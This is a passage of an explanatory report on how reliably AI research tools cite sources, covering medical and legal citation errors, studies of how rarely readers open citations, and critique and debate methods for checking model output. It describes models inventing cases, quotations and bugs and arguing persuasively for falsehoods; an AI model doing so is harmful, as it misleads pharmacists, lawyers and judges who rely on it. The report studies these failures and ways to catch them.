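A report can also become more informative as its percentage of supported claims falls. Suppose Opus 4.6 writes 10 cited claims after two tool calls and 100 after 150 tool calls. At the rates in the table, the short report has 8 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, while the long report has about 58 and 42. However, only a reader who is prepared to check all 100 claims can safely use the long report. The extra searching adds little for a narrow question such as tavorine's maximum dose.

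### Medicine

The Johns Hopkins study described earlier tested models on guidelines that contained the answers. Medical questions are harder to answer from the open web. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Wu and colleagues presented SourceCheckup, an automated check of the sources in medical answers. They found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search had no support in its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

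Those two numbers imply that the unsupported statements were clustered in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, an answer with two statements would have a 51% chance of containing an unsupported one, and an answer with ten would have a 97% chance, but only about half of the answers had a problem. A pharmacist who finds one bad citation in a memo therefore has good reason to be more suspicious of the others. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may have a much lower error rate.

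Medical links also fail unusually often. In a second test, Rao and colleagues collected 168,021 web addresses that three models cited when answering expert-written questions from 32 fields. The share that didn't open ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with healthcare near the top. In healthcare, 17.4% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate in mathematics was 4.0%.

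Pages that refused automated visitors didn't count as failures, so the blocks many journal publishers use probably don't explain the high failure rate. Across all fields, GPT-5.1 cited more than four times as many web addresses per question as Gemini, and its addresses failed about twice as often, so a long list of references under a medical answer isn't a sign that the references are good.

These failures are less dangerous than a page that seems to support a wrong dose, because a pharmacist who finds a dead link at least knows that something is missing.

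### Legal research tools and court filings

Law has the best-known examples of invented references. In June 2023, a federal court in New York fined lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they used ChatGPT for legal research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such errors, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law in the lawyers' filings.

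Many more followed. Using the same database, Langham (2026) counts 11 instances in the United States in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. Worldwide totals may now be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of late November. Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem major because there are so few cases.

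These are counts of cases a court noticed, not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. The decline might mean that models invent fewer cases, that more lawyers check their citations, or that judges have stopped remarking on the problem. The latest figures could also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

In February 2025, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three UK cases of AI hallucination and expected better technology to solve the problem. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) now lists 100 entries, including some in which AI use is only suspected or is disputed. About 64% involve people or companies without a lawyer, 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear.

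It can be hard to tell whether AI produced a false citation. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a challenge to a decision by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. The written record of the decision relied on a 2024 case called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The prosecutor who wrote the record said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The court didn't say how the false citation arose, so the case isn't good evidence about AI.

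It does, however, illustrate the difference between a false citation and a false claim. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but decided that what mattered was whether the legal principles in the record were correct. They rejected the criticisms of those principles, so the invented case did not change the outcome.

An earlier CPS error did come from AI. In July 2026, the CPS admitted that its written submissions to the High Court in an extradition appeal had included two cases invented by AI, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The errors came to light before the hearing.

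Specialized legal tools use retrieval to avoid this kind of mistake, with partial success. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Because these rates apply to whole answers and include several kinds of error, they aren't comparable with the rates for individual citations in research reports. The tests date from 2024, and the tools have changed since.

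In the 2026 case *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted that his appeal briefs contained errors generated by CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* recounts that a member of his staff had uploaded court documents and used the tool to write first drafts. The briefs contained three quotations that appear in no legal authority and misrepresented the rulings in two real cases. The lawyer hadn't checked the drafts properly, and the judges found the errors themselves.

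A lookup in a legal database would have confirmed that both cases existed. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case can pass such a lookup, and even a quick skim, without supporting the argument. A text search would have exposed the three false quotations, but someone had to read both cases to see that the briefs had misrepresented them.

Some judges think this kind of error is becoming more typical. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote an opinion about a brief whose quotations, citations and assertions the case law didn't support (Elrod, 2026). *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the court's remark that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

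Invented cases still ranked first in an analysis on Social Science Space of incidents up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 case, two lawyers filed more than 24 fake citations, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*. The same filings also contained quotations missing from the cited sources and citations that didn't support the argument.

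### Which errors retrieval has reduced

In law, medicine and research reports, retrieval helps most with errors that a program can detect and least with errors that take reading and judgment to detect.

| Error | What retrieval changes | What the audits found |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Gives the model a real source to copy | Over 94% of links open for the leading models in the 2026 audit, but some search models still made up addresses |
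| Dead link | Can add old addresses that no longer work | Under 1% confirmed dead after three models used a link checker |
| False quotation | Supplies the right words, but the model may still alter them | Three in the *Farris* briefs |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Gives the model more text to misread | 23% to 61% of citations for the leading models in the 2026 audit |
| Missing evidence | Helps only if the system searches for the other side | One-sided answers to more than half of debate questions in most deep research modes |

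The evidence that retrieval reduces invented sources is indirect. The research-report audits didn't run the same model on the same questions with and without search, and court cases declined while the models were also improving. Still, there is a simple mechanism behind the improvement, since software can insert an address straight from the search results, though there is no equally simple way to make a sentence agree with the page it cites.

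Most of these numbers describe models that are no longer the best available. The newest models in the research-report audits are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came well before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The link study used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may do much better, but in the Johns Hopkins study the newer Claude Opus 5 often chose quotes that didn't fully support its claims. A hospital that wants an error rate for its own system would learn more from checking 100 of the system's citations by hand than from any of these averages.

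## How readers use citations

A citation helps catch an error only if someone opens it, and most readers don't. The effect of citations on readers who never open the source therefore matters as much as their effect on those who do.

### How often people open a source

The largest dataset comes from ordinary Google searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources that Google places above its results. People opened one of the cited sources on about 1% of their visits to these pages. They opened an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and ended their browsing session on 26%, compared with 16%.

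The summary may not be the cause of these differences, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, but the differences remained when the researchers controlled for the form of the query and for each person's habits. The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the search pages in April, when some summaries might have cited different sources. Most searches also have little at stake, and someone looking up the length of a film, for example, has no reason to check the sources.

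People check somewhat more when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the rates were low for all nine.

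Experts behaved in much the same way in Venkit, Laban and colleagues' *Search Engines in the AI Era* (2025), an earlier study by the lead researchers of *DeepTRACE*. Its 21 participants, who had expertise in fields such as medicine and computing, put questions to Google and to one of three AI search engines in 2024. They opened about four sources per question with Google and about one with the AI engines. The AI engines listed only about four sources, which explains part of the gap. One participant said, "I'll just see that there is a source," and added that they didn't verify it. Another called checking "an additional step which no one wants to do".

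These experts also checked selectively. Some questions were worded to fit their opinions and others to go against them, such as "Why should zoos not exist?" for someone who likes zoos. They opened 0.5 sources on average when the question fitted their view and 1.7 when it didn't. A pharmacist who behaves this way will check a dose of tavorine that looks odd but not a wrong dose that looks normal.

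### Trust without checking

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust by themselves. Each of 303 people asked ten questions of their own, received short answers from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, shown as plain numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the answer, while for others the software picked them at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

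People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The paper reports that even random citations raised trust, although less than valid ones. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%, and they gave those answers lower ratings.

The difference between valid and random citations is a little puzzling because the citation numbers looked identical until a reader hovered over them. The difference must come from the few readers who checked or from chance differences between the groups. The test comparing zero, one and five citations also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

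People who checked may have given lower ratings because seeing a strange address made them suspicious, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional model that was right half the time. Some answers included three links to sources, an explanation, or both. The sources were real and mostly accurate,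 even when Theta was wrong.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation made them more likely to accept both. Sources therefore reduced over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output more often than its accuracy warrants, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

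Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and people opened at least one source in only 26% of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so opening them may not have caused the difference. Still, 37% is low for people who had just opened a mostly accurate source. They spent about two minutes on a question in total, and some probably skimmed.

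In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants opened sources 64% of the time. The tasks differed, but people may well check more carefully when they know someone is watching.

### How both results can hold

Ding and colleagues measured how trustworthy an answer seemed, while Kim and colleagues also measured whether people accepted it. The two can move in opposite directions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and raised their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9. But fewer people accepted the answer, at least partly because some opened the sources and found that Theta was wrong. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when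 it conflicted with the sources.

A citation can help a reader catch an error only if the reader opens it and the source has the correct information. A random citation fails the second condition, because a reader can't discover a wrong dose from an unrelated page.

Suppose a memo gives the wrong dose of tavorine and cites a formulary page that has the right one. Without the citation, 60% of pharmacists would accept the dose. With it, 70% of those who don't open the page accept the dose, because it now looks better supported, and 20% of those who do open the page accept it anyway. If p is the share who open the page, then

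share accepting the wrong dose = 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.2 × p

| Share who open the page | Share who accept the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| 1%, as with Google's summaries | 69.5% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 26%, as in the Theta experiment | 57% |
| 64%, as in the think-aloud study | 38% |

With these numbers, the citation does more good than harm only if more than 20% of pharmacists open it. The acceptance rates are invented, and the 70% is the least certain. In the Theta experiment, people who ignored the sources accepted wrong answers 75.8% of the time, slightly less than the 80.5% for people who had no sources, possibly because people who already knew the answer had less reason to click. Unread citations make errors look more credible without helping readers find them, but it isn't clear that they lead people to accept more errors.

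### Showing the evidence instead of linking to it

If readers won't open a source, the software can show them the evidence directly. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this with 560 people. Each person rated the accuracy of nine answers, of which three were true, three slightly false and three badly false. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the true answer was that it passes through the body. The slightly false version added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the badly false version claimed that it wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

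One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a pre-filled search themselves and upload a screenshot as proof. In both search groups, about 91% of the sets of results contained a correct answer. The table gives the average accuracy ratings, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

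| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Fixed search results lowered people's belief in false answers about as much as their own searches did, but only their own searches raised belief in true answers. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a system seems to be confirming its own answer.

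The slightly false answers still scored above the midpoint of 3 in every group. This is a concern for professional work, where a mistake is much more likely to resemble the blocked intestines than the laughter. The experiment also shows what checking achieves when people have to do it, but not whether they would choose to.

People who had search results rated the models themselves lower overall, at about 3.3 versus 3.55 for people without them. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with bare citations, but two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were false, so the models deserved a lower rating.

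Most of these participants were paid volunteers who lost nothing by being wrong, whereas doctors have more reason to care. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl et al., 2026) describes a randomized study in which 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot the researchers had built. UroBot retrieves from medical sources, cites them within its answers and shows a preview of the source text. Across ten cancer cases, its recommendations scored 73% for correctness, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. Its sources scored 84% for verifiability, compared with 35% for ChatGPT's. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or didn't exist, and 83% didn't point to a specific section.

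The urologists consistently preferred UroBot for both trust and accuracy. But the study compared two whole systems, and UroBot was also right more often, so its previews may not be why the urologists trusted it more. Their preference also doesn't show that the previews would help a urologist notice a wrong recommendation, which is what a hospital choosing a system would most want to know.

### Displays that make checking likelier

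It seems sensible to show the quote beside the claim, use fewer and better citations, and visibly mark unsupported claims. Researchers have tested parts of the first two ideas and most of the third.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, come closest to testing the first. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with the help of an AI system, citing at least four sources. Each person used one of four layouts, which offered the same details about each source (its title, website and a short extract) in different places.

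| Layout | Where the source details appear | Times a person opened a source | Total time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a box, when the mouse is over the citation | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Next to the text that cites the source | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

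These are averages for a whole session, in which the AI system displayed about 26 citations. People opened sources most often when the details were hidden, probably because they had no other easy way to see what a source contained. A preview partly replaces opening the source. That's fine if the preview includes the text that shows whether the claim is right, but these previews were general extracts, and people relied on them heavily. On average, people with hover cards included more than five citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times.

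A language model scored the essays for critical thinking. The sidebar also led to higher scores than the collapsible list when the AI system gave many citations, but lower scores when it gave few. Based on the coefficients, the two layouts would lead to equal scores at very roughly 18 citations per session. Layout had no detectable effect on trust.

A sidebar may also make an answer more persuasive. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four citation displays with a version that had no sources, and only the sidebar increased people's agreement with the claims under discussion. That is good if the claims are well supported, but a sidebar could also make a one-sided answer more convincing.

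Users' opinions of a display don't reliably predict how they use it. Participants in the study by Venkit and colleagues praised Bing Copilot's hover previews for making sources easier to check. But with Copilot they hovered over about two sources per question on average, the same as with the other two engines, and opened fewer than with either of the others. The study's 16 design recommendations, such as giving no answer when the system finds no information, are based on participants' complaints. The researchers didn't test whether following the recommendations leads to more checking.

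None of these experiments measured how many errors readers caught when each claim had an exact supporting quote beside it. The argument for showing such quotes is that the fixed search results helped people who only looked at them, and that reading one sentence takes less effort than opening a page.

The evidence for using fewer citations is weaker. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with one citation as much as answers with five. People shown five were more likely to check citations, though perhaps only because they had more numbers to hover over. None of these studies varied the number of citations and measured how many errors readers caught. Citing sparingly is still reasonable when readers have little time, since a pharmacist in a hurry might check all of ten citations but not all of 60. The case for better citations is stronger, because the sources that helped people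 reject Theta's wrong answers were accurate and relevant.

A more direct test of marking unsupported claims had a disappointing result. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits both an answer and its source scientific papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support, and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The second kind of mark shows where the answer is incomplete, which ordinary citations can't do. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text in two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations.

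The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they edited its text no more than they did with ordinary citations. Many liked the idea of the detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen and they were short of time. The test may also have missed some improvement, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected with 26 people. The measure of reliance was edit distance, the number of single-character changes between the model's text and the edited version, adjusted for length. Correcting "40 mg" to "20 mg" changes only one character, so a medically important correction could barely affect the measure.

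A warning label seems to do little by itself if the reader has no time to act on it. Software could block a memo's release until a person has confirmed, corrected or deleted each marked claim. That would be harder to ignore than a label, but it is only a reasonable idea so far, and a hurried reader could still click "confirm" every time.

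## How critique-based checking works

Most readers don't open citations, so errors can survive even in a well-cited memo. Critique-based checking uses a model to look for these errors, and it takes three main forms.

### Self-critique, separate critics and debate

In self-critique, a single model writes an answer, lists the problems with it when prompted, and rewrites it to fix them. The cycle can repeat until the model finds nothing more to change. This takes little compute and needs no second model, but the model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it critiques an answer as when it writes one.

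A separate critic is a second model, or the same model in a fresh conversation. It receives the question and the answer, and returns comments, each about a specific part of the answer. For example, a comment on the tavorine memo might quote "20 mg twice a day" and point out that this exceeds the memo's own daily maximum of 20 mg. A person then reads the comments and keeps the good ones.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who can be a person or a model. They usually argue for a few rounds, so each can criticize what the other has written. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", where a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. Some newer versions of debate let the second model agree with the first if it finds nothing wrong.

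### Why finding a fault can be easier than being right

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the main argument for critique with a logic puzzle. The solver has to set nine variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a combination that works among the 512 possible ones could take a lot of trial and error. One proposed solution set a and f to false and g to true. The critique pointed to a single condition, "not g, or f, or a". All three parts are false, so the condition fails and the solution is wrong. Anyone can confirm this without knowing the right solution.

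In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this kind of evidence a witness. A witness shows that an answer is wrong, and someone can check it by looking at only a small part of the answer. Counterexamples, failed software tests and internal contradictions are witnesses.

A valid witness proves that the answer is wrong, but the absence of one means only that this critic didn't find a fault in the time it had. Suppose 10 out of 100 memos contain a serious error, and a critic catches six of them and never objects to a good memo. Four of the 94 memos that pass still contain a serious error, so the error rate falls from 10% before the check to about 4% among the memos that pass.

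Marro and colleagues tested the argument with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered each other's questions and criticized the answers. The researchers used GPT-5.4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, 16% of the worst model's answers were correct, compared with 99% of the best model's, but all eight agreed with GPT-5.4 on critiques 88% to 96% of the time. A model that gets most answers wrong can therefore still be fairly reliable at critique.

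This is good evidence for mathematics, but it probably makes critique look easier than it is elsewhere. Raw agreement can be high without good judgment, as with the judge model that approves everything, and GPT-5.4 can be wrong. In the main stage of the benchmark, the critic had also written the question and its own answer, which had survived criticism from every other model. The critic of a memo rarely has such a good answer to compare with. Some wrong answers also went undetected. About 4% of pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

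The argument fails when the critic lacks the facts it needs to show the fault. If a memo wrongly gives 40 mg as the maximum dose of tavorine for patients with poor kidney function, nothing else in the memo contradicts the figure, and no calculation will reveal the mistake. The evidence is a line in the formulary. A critic without the formulary can object from memory, but the pharmacist then has to weigh one model's memory against another's. Much of a cited analysis consists of claims like this, which have to be checked against a source.

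### Two early systems

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries by having it imitate critiques people had written. They then asked people to list as many faults as they could in summaries of fairly long texts. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the model. For a story about a quiet king, one critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

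People with the model's help listed about 50% more faults than people working alone. They found something to criticize in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people without help. The extra faults might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. People found 45% of these flaws with the model's help and 27% without it.

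The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the faults valid when people had the model's help and 73% when they didn't. People with help listed more faults, so they also listed more invalid ones. The reported figures imply about 0.4 per summary with help and 0.2 without. Most of the model's critiques were about missing material, and the largest increase was in minor faults.

The researchers also found that models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw. The gap between detecting and explaining flaws didn't clearly shrink as the models got larger. A model that writes no critique may therefore still have some internal sign that something is wrong.

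Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three tries.
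2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code.
3. A reward model learned to predict which critiques they would prefer.
4. CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave the contractors known faults to look for when they judged a critique. Without these bugs, the contractors would have had to judge critiques of code whose faults nobody knew.

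CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each snippet. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, the snippets were short, and the inserted bugs differed from models' usual mistakes.

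CriticGPT also invented bugs. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, and the researchers describe the rate as still "quite high". They could adjust it by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also included more invented and trivial ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques improved on this trade-off by catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while keeping fewer of the bugs it invented.

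In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The 24% figure also means that roughly three out of four flags didn't reveal a serious problem.

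Later research has moved toward prompting ordinary models to criticize, without special training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that earlier debate experiments found clear gains when the judge couldn't see the source text, but small gains or none when the judge could see everything. They investigate when a critic helps a judge who has the same information as the critic.

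### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem and argue for its solution. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a program can check.

The table shows the critic's errors and how much higher or lower the judge scored with debate than with consultancy. The score averages two F1 values, one for recognizing correct solutions and one for recognizing incorrect ones.

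| Critic and judge | Problems | Wrong solutions the critic accepted | Right solutions it rejected | Change in judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |

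The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The paper reports the critics' errors as shares of all problems, and by that measure they accepted wrong solutions on 7% to 20% of problems. The table instead divides by the number of wrong solutions, which shows that even the best of these critics missed more than a fifth of them.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In one case, a program had to build a tree with a given total. The critic pointed out that the smallest total for three nodes is 5, but the program accepted 3. The judge worked through this example and rejected the program, which it had approved when it saw no critique.

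In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge often decided whether to believe the critic instead of checking its claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed when only the author argued, but in only 31% when a critic took part. In one case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when it should have printed 1. The critic identified that input but misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for zero and approved the program with 99% confidence.

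Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the later rounds of debate. For the Claude models, a single critique cost about half as much as a full debate. An answer followed by one critique and a judgment is therefore a sensible starting point.

Debate helps less when the judge is stronger. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge already did well without a critic. With the 122B judge and simpler instructions, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers haven't shown that the result carries over to problems without checkable answers.

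They sorted the mistakes in the judges' and critics' reasoning into three overlapping types.

| Type of error | What the model does | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited framing | Accepts the author's rule or method and checks the answer against that | At least 89% of the wrong puzzle solutions that judges approved |
| Shortcut | Repeats somebody's claim as if it had checked it | At least 92% of the wrong programs that the two unsuccessful judges approved |
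| Rationalization | Builds a plausible argument for the wrong verdict | At least 67% of the right solutions that judges rejected |

Claude Opus did the sorting, and nobody has yet compared its labels with human ones, so the percentages are rough. Inherited framing seems the most worrying type for a written analysis. Suppose a memo calculates an adult's tavorine dose with a formula meant for children. A critic could repeat the arithmetic, get the same number and approve the dose without asking whether the formula applies.

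### How critiques mislead

An invented fault can be as detailed as a real one. In the programming experiment, a Qwen critic traced a correct program without running it, skipped a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics invented faults more often in code than in puzzles, probably because a false trace looks convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program.

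Even a low rate of invented faults can produce more false objections than real ones when most claims are right. Suppose a memo has 50 claims, one of which is wrong, and the critic has the error rates of Qwen3.5-122B in the table. The critic would object to about two of the 49 right claims and have a 73% chance of catching the wrong one. The pharmacist would have to investigate about three objections to find one real error, and would miss that error in about a quarter of such memos.

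Trivial faults waste time in a similar way. A model told to find problems will usually list some, even when the answer is perfect. Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by having the model separately estimate whether an answer had any flaws and how helpful each critique was. Elasky and colleagues recommend letting critics agree with an answer, which is easier to do with an ordinary model. Asking only for faults that would change the reader's decision also helps.

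A model that checks an analysis may make the same error as the model that wrote it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning of small open models. On grade-school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek's R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without mentioning the mistake. They seldom recovered when the faulty reasoning was their own.

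The paper gives that second recovery rate as at most 1.9% of all problems, including those the model reasoned through correctly. As a share of the problems with faulty reasoning, it ranges from zero to about 11%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the models could solve most of the problems with inserted mistakes, while the natural mistakes occurred on problems that were hard for them. Still, if a model has wrongly learned that tavorine's limit is 40 mg, asking the same model to check the memo is unlikely to help. A critic from another developer is a better choice, though two models trained on the same websites may both have learned the same error.

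A wrong argument can also be persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models tried to change people's minds in conversation. When people had little confidence in their first answer, the models were as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths. Arguments for falsehoods were less persuasive than arguments for truths only when people were already confident of the truth. Such confidence offers limited protection, because people rarely felt that sure, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who needs help with an analysis will often have little confidence in their own answer, so a fluent objection could talk them out of a correct claim.

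A critic's ability to find omissions depends on what text it has. The critic in the summary experiment could list so much missing material because it had the original text. A critic given only the tavorine memo can't point out that the next paragraph of the formulary warns about a common antibiotic. It might suggest checking for drug interactions, but it could suggest that for any drug.

### Critics that use evidence

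Several of these failures become less likely when the critic can look things up. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CRITIC*. A model answered a factual question from memory, then searched Google, read up to 400 characters of the top page, and checked whether its answer was plausible and true. It could repeat the search several times before writing a critique and a corrected answer, with up to three rounds of correction. In a second version, the model had no search tool and wrote the "evidence" itself.

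The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, for 500 questions from each of three datasets.

| Model and dataset | First answer | Critique from memory | Critique with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT, HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ | 44.2% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
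| text-davinci-003, TriviaQA | 67.4% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| text-davinci-003, HotpotQA | 33.7% | 34.9% | 38.7% |

Critique from memory made little difference, and on one dataset it made the older text-davinci-003 worse. Critique with search improved every result. Part of that gain must come from the search, since the first answers were written without it. But in another test, the models searched before writing their first answers, and critique with search still improved five of the six results. These are 2023 models, and current ones may criticize better from memory, but their training data still wouldn't include a private formulary.

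Even with search, the critic made some correct answers wrong. Gou and colleagues also ran an idealized version that corrected only wrong answers. On AmbigNQ, ChatGPT scored 69.6% in this version and 62.0% in the normal one. Out of 500 questions, that implies the critique fixed about 89 wrong answers and ruined about 38 right ones. A system that applies every correction automatically will therefore introduce new errors. For a drug dose, it is safer to show the critique to a person and keep the original answer until they decide whether to change it.

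Debate can use evidence too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the debate, but not the story. Whenever a debater quoted the story, software searched for the exact words and marked the quote as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes.

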